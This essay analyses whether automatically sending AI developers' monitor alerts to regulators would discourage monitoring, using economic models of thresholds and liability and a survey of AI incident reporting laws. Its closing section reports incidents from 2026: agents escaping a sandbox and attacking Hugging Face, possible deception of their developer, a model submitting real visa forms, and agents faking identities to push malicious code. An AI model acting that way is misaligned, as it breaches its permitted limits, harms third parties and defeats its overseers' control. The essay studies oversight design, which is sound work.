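# Does sending AI developers' automated alerts to regulators discourage monitoring?

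## What an automated alert is, and why sending it to a regulator might discourage monitoring

Companies that develop large AI models run programs called monitors that check how the models are used and what they do. Some monitors scan what people type into a chatbot for signs of fraud, self-harm or planned violence. Others check AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, for actions the developer never authorized. When a monitor detects something suspicious enough, it raises an alert, and an employee may then investigate whether anything is really wrong.

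Governments have begun to ask for some of what these companies find. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes existing reporting duties as narrow and fragmented. In October 2026 a White House task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). These rules and plans all concern incidents, which are events that people have judged to be real problems of a defined kind.

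A government could go further and require external routing, which means sending alerts automatically to a body outside the company, such as a regulator, as they fire. The company would not choose which alerts to send. The regulator would learn of problems early, and the company could not hide them. But the company controls the monitors, so if every alert brings it trouble, it may build fewer monitors or set them to fire less often. Companies afraid of blame might instead send the regulator too many doubtful reports.

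### From a score to an incident

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot which garden pesticides an autopsy would miss. The monitor in this case is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and it scores the message from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles real planning of harm. The message scores 0.83, which triggers an alert because the company has set the threshold at 0.80. If the threshold were 0.85, there would be no alert and nobody would review the message.

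The next step is triage, in which reviewers sort alerts into false alarms and real problems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior, and then dismiss it, escalate it or ban the account. A limited subset of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, says that "a small team" reviews such cases first. A reviewer would probably dismiss the novelist's alert after finding forty pages of detective story above it. If the reviewer had found a named husband and a shopping list instead, the alert would have been closer to becoming an incident.

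A large developer runs several such chains at once. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers that analyze flagged exchanges more thoroughly, and offline monitors that periodically search stored logs for failures the fast filters miss.

External routing would send the regulator a copy of the alert once the score of 0.83 had passed the 0.80 threshold, before triage, when no reviewer had opened it. An incident report is sent only after people have reached a conclusion.

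An invented example shows why the point at which alerts go to the regulator matters. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which involve a real plan to hurt someone. It catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. That produces about 10,090 alerts, fewer than one in a hundred of them about a real danger. If the company lowers the threshold so that the monitor catches 99 of the 100 but flags one in every hundred harmless conversations, the day's alerts rise to about 100,000. The monitor catches nine more real cases but raises about 90,000 more false alarms. False alarms far outnumber real cases here because real cases are so rare, not because the software is faulty.

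OpenAI publishes neither its thresholds nor its alert counts in its account of triage, so the true proportions at a large developer are unknown. Sidhu and colleagues report that high alert volumes already create significant extra work for the people who must check them, and they expect balancing sensitivity against workload to get harder. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says in Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". There would be more raw alerts than suspicions, because an alert can occur without a person suspecting anything.

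The lack of human review also affects the quality of the alerts. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, goes further in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. He says current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder, or a scientist studying pathogens for safety reasons, from someone planning a crime. He thinks a credible threat shows only in patterns across several sessions. A regulator receiving individual alerts would have to triage them itself, with less context than the company has.

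The last difference between an alert and an incident, who defines it, matters most to the argument. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident"; one kind is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. A developer can dispute whether an event fits that definition but can't change it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state might regulate such models, lists the choice of reportable events first among the decisions in designing a reporting system. Under external routing, the company makes that choice, because an alert occurs when a score passes a threshold that the company's own engineers set and can easily change. Companies also have some control over what incident reporting captures, since a company that never looks will find fewer incidents. But unlike alert scores, deaths and injuries tend to come to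 light in other ways.

### The argument in four premises

The case that external routing would discourage monitoring runs as follows.

1. The developer decides which monitors exist and where their thresholds lie.
2. A routed alert brings the developer costs.
3. Those costs can exceed what the alert is worth to the developer.
4. Outsiders cannot easily see monitoring that nobody built.

If all four hold, some developers will monitor less than they otherwise would, and hardly anyone outside will notice.

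Developers currently control their own monitors, but the law could take away part of that control. A legislature could require monitoring as well as reporting, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the major regulations and standards already tend to place the primary responsibility for monitoring on the companies that develop, provide or deploy AI. A legislature could also put someone else in charge of looking for threats. Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes it, would have an independent evaluator, rather than the developer, report an imminent catastrophic threat to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* adds that companies would have to let evaluators review their models routinely. Both measures would still leave the developer some control, because a rule that a monitor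 must exist doesn't determine how sensitive it must be, and an evaluator who comes periodically doesn't set the alert threshold day to day.

Sending an alert to a regulator can harm the company in several ways. The regulator may open an enforcement case, or tell the company to stop a training run or a release while it investigates. Staff must answer questions about alerts they would otherwise have closed quickly. Alerts that become public may embarrass the company, and anyone who later sues can cite them as proof that it had warning. Plaintiffs already use internal flags in this way. In March 2026, Google was sued by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who had killed himself after what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the law professor Anat Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), the complaint alleges that the account was flagged 38 times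 in five weeks and that Google never restricted it.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to such legal exposure by keeping less on record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, says that companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that forensic findings are buried because they would be evidence of negligence. It cites cyber insurance as an example. Those findings come from investigations after a breach, which differ from automated alerts about chatbot users, though the motive for keeping less on record would be the same.

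However, the burden on the developer depends on what the regulator does with the alert, and the regulator doesn't have to do much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a government can collect reports to learn about risks and warn users without necessarily placing further requirements on firms. If a regulator could neither punish the developer nor publish information because of an alert, sending it would burden the developer with little beyond staff time. Whether legal protections can reduce the burden that far depends on their wording and how much companies trust them.

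Alerts help a developer ban a dangerous user or repair an agent before the agent damages a customer's systems. If those benefits outweighed the costs of routing alerts to a regulator, even heavy costs would not discourage monitoring. But only alerts about real dangers bring those benefits, while every alert adds routing costs. In the first invented example above, the developer would bear the costs of routing about 112 alerts for each real danger it learned of. Predicting where a developer would then set its threshold requires a formal model, but the pressure is toward fewer alerts.

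Companies can also face legal risk for not monitoring, and this is the weakest point in the argument that sending alerts to regulators discourages it. After the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia in February 2026, victims' families and the provincial government brought a claim that OpenAI had known of the killer's dangerous conversations and failed to act, TechCentral.ie reports. A company that had switched off its monitors might fare no better, since Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness as a defense now that the harm is well known, though this is untested. However, both the Gavalas and the Tumbler Ridge claims rest on what the company allegedly knew, so a cautious lawyer could read them as a reason for a company to know less.

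The remaining assumption is that outsiders can't tell when a monitor is missing. Criminologists call crimes that never enter the official record the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI incidents that developers have not disclosed. The best objection, also from that work, is that outsiders do find undisclosed activity. A dataset from Transluce, an organization outside the developers, moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, two months before any disclosed incident, and possibly to November 2025. Employees can also speak up, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats whistleblowers and independent evaluators as ways to learn what companies do not volunteer.

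Such discoveries show that an event occurred, however, and give little evidence of why the company missed it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Gaps in coverage are evidently common even where nobody has a motive to leave them, so a gap that a company left on purpose would look much like the others.

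### Two predictions

Lior, who teaches at Drexel University, states the discouragement argument most plainly. She asks whether AI companies should have a duty to warn people whom their users threaten, similar to the duty therapists have in California. In the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist with good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. In an article for a general audience, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), Lior warns that companies might monitor less to avoid gaining knowledge that would trigger the duty, reasoning that they cannot be liable for what they do not know.

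A duty to warn differs from sending alerts to a regulator, so the argument needs a small change to apply here. Sending an alert doesn't change what the company knows, because the monitor has fired either way. But it gives the regulator a dated copy that the company cannot lose or explain away, and the only sure way to prevent that is not to generate the alert.

In the *Tarasoff* article, Lior also warns that an overly broad duty might instead push companies to surveil their users more. She proposes a narrow duty that begins only after a system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the flag, which would spare the authorities most of the false alarms. A company could still limit its duties by reviewing fewer flags.

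Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, predicts nearly the reverse. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he writes about Tumbler Ridge and argues that a legal duty to report would give companies a strong incentive to err on the side of caution. The police would receive large numbers of referrals about ambiguous language and would have to gather the context needed to tell a threat from a short story. This is defensive reporting, in which a company passes on weak signals so that nobody can blame it for missing one. Diab also considers a compromise in which companies report to an independent commission staffed with threat assessors. He grants that it could reduce over-reporting, but the commission would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations and would still see only fragments of language.

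Both predictions could come true at once, because Lior's is about whether a company will look and Diab's is about what it will do with whatever it finds. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) expected both outcomes for an earlier technology, online services. Kenneth Zeran had sued America Online for being slow to take down hoax advertisements that carried his telephone number, and the federal appeals court considered what would happen if online services became liable for defamatory messages once somebody had notified them. Wilkinson, the chief judge, thought that services would remove messages on notification whether or not they were defamatory, and that they would stop screening because it would bring them more notice and so more liability. The court upheld the services' immunity, so his forecast was never tested.

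Fear of blame makes the combination plausible for AI companies as well. A company will want a sensitive monitor for the kinds of problems everyone expects it to catch, because it would be blamed for missing one. If nobody yet looks for a problem, the company won't be blamed for failing to look either, and a new monitor can only bring it trouble. Under strict external routing, the company cannot pad its reports by hand, so it could over-report only by lowering its alert thresholds.

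Imagine a developer with ten monitors, each of which raises 100 alerts a week. Routing begins. The developer drops the six that cover the murkiest problems and lowers the thresholds on the other four until each raises 400. The regulator now receives 1,600 alerts a week where the old arrangement would have given it 1,000, and might well conclude that monitoring had improved, although six kinds of problem now go unwatched. The total number of reports is therefore a poor test of either prediction. Better evidence for Lior's would be any of the following:

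- After a reporting rule takes effect, the companies under it retire monitors or raise thresholds, and comparable companies outside it do not.
- Users, journalists or outside researchers are the first to discover a growing share of incidents.
- Internal documents or former employees show that lawyers advised against a monitor because of what it might find.
- Monitoring recovers when lawmakers reduce the penalties that follow from a report.

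Diab's prediction would gain support from a different set of facts:

- Reports rise after the duty begins, while the share on which the recipient can act falls.
- Companies lower their thresholds, or reviewers stop closing doubtful alerts and pass them on.
- The rise is steepest where the law punishes a missed case heavily and a needless report not at all.

A fall in reports would prove little by itself, since a safer product would also lead to fewer reports. If monitors and thresholds stayed the same despite a large change in the rules, that would be evidence against both predictions.

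## How reporting costs change a developer's choice of alert threshold

External routing makes alerts more expensive, and a short calculation shows how a developer that looks only at its own costs would respond.

### The rule for raising an alert

Suppose a monitor scores every session, meaning one conversation or one run of an AI agent, and a small share p of the sessions are bad. Four amounts of money matter to the developer:

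- B is what catching a bad session is worth to it, for instance because it can ban a fraudster before his victims sue.
- c is the cost of triage for each alert.
- k is the extra cost that routing adds to a false alarm, such as staff time spent answering the regulator's questions.
- K is the extra cost that routing adds to a true alert, which may include a fine, a lawsuit or a delayed release.

Now take a session whose score gives it a probability q of being bad. If the developer raises an alert, it gains B − c − K when the session is bad and loses c + k when the session is harmless. If it raises no alert, it gains and loses nothing. So an alert pays when

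q × (B − c − K) > (1 − q) × (c + k)

or, after rearranging, when the odds q/(1 − q) exceed (c + k)/(B − c − K). By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before anyone saw the score, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among bad sessions than among harmless ones. The developer should therefore raise an alert when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (c + k)/(B − c − K)

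The first factor is large because bad sessions are rare, and routing doesn't affect it. Routing raises the second factor because k increases the numerator and K reduces the denominator. When K reaches B − c, the denominator is zero, so no score is high enough to justify an alert, and even a perfectly accurate monitor would give the developer no net benefit.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A developer handles 1,000,000 sessions in a quarter, and 100 of them are bad. The scores of harmless sessions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores of bad sessions follow the same distribution, but with a mean of 3. The likelihood ratio at a score x is therefore e^(3x − 4.5), so each additional point multiplies the odds that a session is bad by about 20.

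A catch is worth $100,000 to the developer and triage costs $50 per alert. Without routing, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of 9,999 × 50/99,950, or about 5, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.04. The developer catches 83 of the 100 bad sessions and reviews about 20,800 false alarms. It accepts this many false alarms because one catch is worth the cost of 2,000 reviews, so any session with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being bad is worth reviewing.

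The law now sends every alert to a regulator, which adds $200 to the cost of a false alarm and $60,000 to the cost of a true one. The required likelihood ratio rises to about 63 and the threshold to 2.88. The developer catches 55 bad sessions and has about 2,000 false alarms. The table compares this outcome with several variations.

| Arrangement | Alert pays if the chance of a bad session exceeds | Threshold | Bad sessions caught | False alarms |
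|---|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | 1 in 2,000 | 2.04 | 83 | 20,800 |
| Routing (k = $200, K = $60,000) | 1 in 160 | 2.88 | 55 | 2,000 |
| Routing with a safe harbor (k = $200, K = 0) | 1 in 400 | 2.57 | 67 | 5,000 |
| Routing with free false alarms (k = 0, K = $60,000) | 1 in 800 | 2.34 | 74 | 9,600 |
| Routing plus an expected penalty of $300,000 per missed case | 1 in 1,360 | 2.17 | 80 | 15,200 |

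A safe harbor that removed the whole $60,000 would recover only 12 of the 28 lost catches. The $200 charge on false alarms raises the threshold more, even though it is 300 times smaller, because the developer pays it so often. At the old threshold of 2.04, finding one more bad session means flagging about 2,000 more harmless ones. The $200 charges on those total $400,000, compared with $60,000 for the one true alert. A law that shields companies from fines but makes them explain every false alarm would therefore address only the smaller part of the problem.

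The ranking reverses if the danger is that the developer will scrap the monitor. Before any fixed running costs, the monitor earns the developer about $7.3 million a quarter without routing and $1.7 million with routing. The safe harbor raises the lower figure to $5.4 million, while making false alarms free raises it only to $2.5 million. If the monitor costs $3 million a quarter to run, the developer will keep it under the safe harbor but drop it if only the false alarms are free. K therefore has more influence than k on whether a monitor exists, but less on how sensitive it is.

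The developer's original threshold may not have been the right one. If each bad session does $1 million of harm, most of it to other people, a developer that counted all of that harm would set its threshold at about 1.27, catching 96 bad sessions and raising about 102,000 false alarms. Routing would then worsen an existing shortfall in detection. But reviewers would also read the private conversations of about 102,000 harmless users, and the $50 triage cost does not include that loss of privacy.

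### Penalties for missed cases

Lawmakers can counteract reporting costs by punishing a company for the bad sessions it fails to flag. In the last row of the table, each missed case costs the developer $300,000 on average, as it would if the developer had a one in ten chance of paying a $3 million fine. Catching a bad session is then worth $300,000 more to the developer, so the denominator of the formula rises from $39,950 to $339,950. Even with the full costs of routing, the developer catches 80 bad sessions, nearly as many as before.

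If the penalty exceeded about $460,000 per missed case, the developer would set its threshold lower than it did before routing began and send the regulator more alerts than it had thought worth reviewing for its own purposes. Diab predicts this defensive reporting for AI companies, and the economist Előd Takáts has modeled something similar in banks. The formula produces Lior's prediction and Diab's at different penalties, without assuming that the developer is unusually timid or unscrupulous.

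This calculation assumes that the penalty also applies to a developer with no monitor. Such a developer would miss all 100 bad sessions and expect to pay $30 million, so it would have a strong incentive to run one. If the law instead penalized a missed case only when the developer had a monitor that should have caught it, running the monitor at its best threshold would lose the developer about $6.7 million a quarter, while switching it off would cost nothing. The same $300,000 penalty can therefore lead a developer to run a very sensitive monitor or none at all, depending on whether developers without a monitor are also penalized.

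A 2009 report in The New York Times found that some slaughterhouses would not sell to grinders who tested the meat for E. coli, a bacterium that can cause fatal food poisoning. A grinder's positive test can point back to the slaughterhouse, which may then have to recall meat it sold to other customers. In the terms used above, the grinder got much of the benefit of testing, while the slaughterhouse faced much of K and could prevent the test by refusing the sale. The report is 17 years old, so it is better evidence of the motive to prevent testing than of how the meat trade works today. A model developer could have the same motive if a business that built a product on its model started monitoring that exposed the model's faults.

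### When a company's own policing increases its fines

Legal scholars identified a version of this problem in corporate crime. American law has traditionally held a company strictly liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, which means the company is liable however careful it was, even if the employees disobeyed express instructions. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, proved mathematically that such a rule can discourage companies from policing themselves. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, used that result to compare liability rules.

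Arlen and Kraakman assume that a company maximizes its profits and that the government may obtain whatever the company discovers, for example by subpoena. Monitoring then lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some employees from committing offenses, but raises them by making the government more likely to learn of the offenses that still happen. They call the second effect the "liability enhancement effect".

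In one numerical example, five employees commit an offense if the company doesn't monitor, and each offense has a one in five chance of being detected, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor, only three employees commit the offense, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of the monitoring. A bigger fine doesn't help, because it raises the company's expected costs more if it monitors than if it doesn't.

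In a milder version of the example, monitoring cuts the number of offenses from five to two and raises the chance of detection only to one in three. The expected number of fines falls from one to two-thirds, so the company has some reason to monitor. But it saves only a third of a fine by preventing three offenses. If the government has set the fine so that the company pays on average for the harm each offense does, that saving equals the harm from one offense, so the company will monitor, but less than it should.

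Routing alerts to regulators would strengthen this effect. Arlen and Kraakman note that the effect grows with the risk that the government will get the company's information, and routing makes that certain for every alert. But they find that strict liability works well for measures that prevent offenses without making the company more likely to be caught, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse. An AI monitor that halts an agent before it deletes a customer's files is partly such a measure. The developer benefits from the avoided damage, which is part of B, but also bears the cost of the record.

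Arlen and Kraakman would make liability depend on whether the company monitored properly. In the first example, if the fine is twice the cost of good monitoring, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay one fine. A company that monitors well pays only for the monitoring, which is half as much, because it owes nothing for the offenses it failed to deter. For most situations, though, Arlen and Kraakman prefer high penalties that shrink when a company monitors and reports but never disappear, so that the price of the company's products still reflects the harm they cause.

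The remedy's main difficulty is that a court or regulator would have to know what good monitoring is. Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a poorly specified duty would lead to some monitoring, whereas strict liability might lead to none. They also expect courts to find it easier to judge equipment such as video cameras than human effort. A regulator could easily read an alert threshold, such as 2.88, but couldn't judge it without knowing how the scores of harmless and bad sessions are distributed. It might do better to feed the monitor planted examples and count how many it flags.

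### What a reported violation should cost

If the penalty for a reported violation is too high, companies will avoid finding violations, and if there is no penalty, they may not bother to prevent them. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out a penalty between these extremes. In their basic model, people commit a harmful act if they gain more from it than they expect to pay in fines. The authority examines some of the population at random and fines the offenders it finds. Kaplow and Shavell then let offenders confess and pay a smaller but certain penalty, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of examination.

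If the fine is $500,000 and the chance of examination is one in ten, an offender who confesses pays $50,000. Offenders who stay silent expect to pay the same amount on average, so they lose nothing by confessing, and the act is no more tempting than before. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people who are indifferent tell the truth. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess.

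For AI developers, this suggests a way to bring K close to zero without an amnesty. Suppose a developer has committed a violation, and there is a one in ten chance that outsiders will discover it and the developer will be fined $500,000. Its expected loss is $50,000 whether or not it knows about the violation. If an alert that reveals the violation also costs it $50,000, the developer still pays for the violation, but monitoring has not increased its expected loss.

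That works only if the chance of outside discovery is the same whether or not the company monitors, which Arlen and Kraakman doubt. Some misuse of a chatbot leaves traces only in the developer's own logs. If nobody else is likely to find it, the developer will report it only if the penalty for doing so is close to zero. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that actual discounts for self-reporting are too small, observing that they are often modest even when people who stay silent have a good chance of escaping punishment.

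Kaplow and Shavell's model has nothing that corresponds to k, because people in it know what they have done and innocent people never report themselves. They acknowledge that in reality a firm may not know, for instance, that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. They also consider the cost of handling reports. If an examination costs $10,000 and one offender in ten would have had one, each confession saves the authority $1,000 on average. If handling a case costs $500, each confession also adds $450 on average, because without the confessions the authority would have handled only one case in ten. The net saving is $550 per confession.

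Raw alerts would eliminate that margin. The worked example has about 36 false alarms for every true alert under routing without a safe harbor. At $500 each, the false alarms would cost the regulator about $18,000 for every real case it received. Kaplow and Shavell's case for self-reporting therefore supports incident reports much better than it supports external routing.

### Disclosure duties and the decision to test

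Another group of models concerns sellers who can test their products and may have to tell customers the results. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached what they call a paradoxical result: a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their model. If disclosure is voluntary, customers can assume that a silent seller tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller loses sales by staying silent. If disclosure is mandatory, customers can instead assume that a silent seller is obeying the law and hasn't tested.

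*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that each sell a different product and don't know how dangerous it is. Each firm can pay to find out, at a cost that varies from firm to firm, and customers can't tell whether it has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes a good result and hides a bad one. Customers are only somewhat wary of silent firms, because they can't distinguish those hiding a bad result from those that never tested.

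Mandatory disclosure makes testing less valuable to a firm because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and, if it doesn't test, customers no longer suspect it of hiding one. Fewer firms test as a result, but some still do because a firm can set a better price once it and its customers know the danger. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that, with a straight-line demand curve, the information is worth half as much to a firm under mandatory disclosure as it is to society.

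They conclude that either rule can be better overall, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more. In the worked example, there is a similar tradeoff. Routing would bring the regulator 55 cases it might otherwise never have seen, but 28 cases the developer would have caught would go unnoticed. Routing may still be worthwhile if the regulator can do far more than the developer with a case, for instance by connecting it to activity on other companies' services.

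The comparison with alerts is imperfect. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model test partly in the hope of good news they can advertise, but an alert is nearly always bad news, so in that respect a developer has less reason to monitor than these firms have to test. However, a developer can also act on an alert by banning a user or repairing its AI model, whereas firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model cannot use test results to make their products safer.

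Polinsky and Shavell's findings on strict liability seem to contradict those of Arlen and Kraakman. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for all the harm its product does has the same incentive to test under either disclosure rule, because customers who expect full compensation don't care how dangerous the product is. But they assume that the firm pays for the harm whether or not it has tested, while Arlen and Kraakman assume that a company often escapes detection, and so payment, unless its own monitoring reveals the misconduct. A death that leads to a lawsuit is closer to the first assumption, while an attempted fraud recorded only in the developer's logs is closer to the second.

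Polinsky and Shavell add that if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, a disclosure duty would have no such drawback. Actual testing rules are much cruder. American regulations require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A duty to monitor AI systems could leave similar gaps, since a rule can cover only the dangers its drafters have thought of.

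A further objection is that companies may collect too much information when they are free to keep it to themselves. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads to socially excessive spending on information and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Some information only helps its owner bargain, and society loses little if nobody pays to acquire it. This objection has limited force against monitors that prevent crimes or accidents, but some of what a developer learns by scanning conversations may only help it bargain.

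### Telling ignorance from concealment

A regulator can inspect a company it suspects of under-reporting, but an inspector who finds an unreported problem may not be able to tell whether the company hid it or never knew about it. Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, built this difficulty into a model of laws that require firms to report computer break-ins. They assume that firms have little reason to report voluntarily, and that the regulator audits firms and punishes those that fail to report. They find that even under optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses, it may be hard to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm.

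If alerts went directly to the regulator, the company couldn't conceal them, so an unreported case would mean that the monitor didn't fire or didn't exist. A monitor might have missed the case by chance, or the company might have set the threshold high so that it would miss such cases. To find out which, an inspector would have to examine the monitors and their settings.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, recommend making the size of a fine depend on how much effort the firm put into looking for violations. They studied the audits firms use to check their own compliance with environmental law. Some commentators think these audits are too rare because firms fear that the findings will be used against them. Firms need separate incentives to look for violations and to correct them. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that conventional remedies fail to provide both, but that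 fines linked to investigative effort can. Forgiving whatever a firm reports is simpler, but Guerrero and Innes found that sweeping immunity for self-audits increased toxic pollution in American states, while limited legal protection tended to reduce it.

Mandatory breach reporting may also lead firms to spend too much on monitoring. In the model in Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), firms that have to share information with the authorities spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices may shift their priorities toward prevention. One likely reason is that an auditor who can't tell whether a firm missed a breach or hid it will punish the firm either way, so detecting breaches protects it from penalties. An AI developer under similar pressure might pay for more monitors with money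 it would otherwise spend on making its models harder to misuse.

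## What frontier AI laws make developers report, and how monitoring changed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Deviant Machines*, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared message board in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. A monitor that scored every message might have raised thousands of alerts. Under the frontier AI laws, all of this would count as at most one incident, which OpenAI may not have had to report.

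None of the laws and bills described below would make developers send regulators alerts that nobody has reviewed, so current law is far from external routing.

### Which events developers must report

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list four kinds of critical safety incident that such a company must report:

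- death or injury from loss of control of a model;
- harm on a catastrophic scale, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in identical terms, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis of the Hugging Face breach. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

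In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Companies that haven't, such as Meta, must show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Signatories report "serious incidents", and the deadline depends on the harm.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would replace the state reporting rules with a federal rule and cover some events in which nobody gets hurt. It was still a proposal in mid-September, when the broadcaster CNA noted in an explainer that the United States had no general requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm.

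| Rule | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The four kinds listed above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, the police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same four kinds | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | A designated state office |
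| Code of Practice (EU) | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | European AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Catastrophic harm; unauthorized access to weights; deception of the developer; loss of control, even without injury | 72 hours | Commerce Department |

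The state reports are short. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a New York report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU asks signatories for more. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report must cover the incident's root cause and any patterns they detected while monitoring the model after release.

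Incident reports are only partly confidential. The California Legislature exempted SB 53 incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain one by request. But the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, and the exemption doesn't prevent an injured person from suing on other grounds and demanding the company's own records. According to IRMI, New York's law doesn't let private citizens sue under the Act itself and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The EU can share what it receives with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

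Kodama and Chen do not describe any rule in California or the EU that sets how much a developer must monitor or how sensitive its monitors must be. The closest requirement in SB 53 is that large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, publish a safety framework and follow it. A company whose framework promised to scan everything its internal agents do would have to do so. But each company writes its own framework, and it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of only "appropriate monitoring". Under the Code of Practice, signatories are assumed to track incidents and monitor after release, and they must tell users and business customers how to report problems. Those reports give a company a second source of information about problems, one that doesn't depend on its alert thresholds. In New York, the public will be able to report incidents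 directly to the state.

The definitions exclude much of what happened in 2026. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the Hugging Face breach was "arguably" not reportable under the state laws. Three of the four categories require physical injury or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused neither. The fourth is deception, and the agents may have deceived OpenAI, though it is unclear whether they hid what they were doing. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test they were taking measured hacking ability and was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. But the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

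Other incidents that year would probably fail the same test. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model practicing on a copy of a US government form had found the real form on a State Department website after the copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, but the department processed none of them. The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 evaluations of agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models, with internet access deliberately switched on. *Deviant Machines* reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those evaluations. In one case, agents invented identities to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused, so there was no injury to report.

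Arnold and Llerena object to laws that make a report due only once a company knows whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous the episode was, because the company often can't tell until somebody has investigated. They would instead require reports of anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behavior and security failures. The duty to report would then arise earlier, closer to the alert, and more discoveries would bring a developer work or trouble.

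### The White House's demand for disclosure

On October 9, 2026, Axios reported that the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, had told developers that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarizes the Axios report. But its statement included no penalty for refusing and no means of enforcement.

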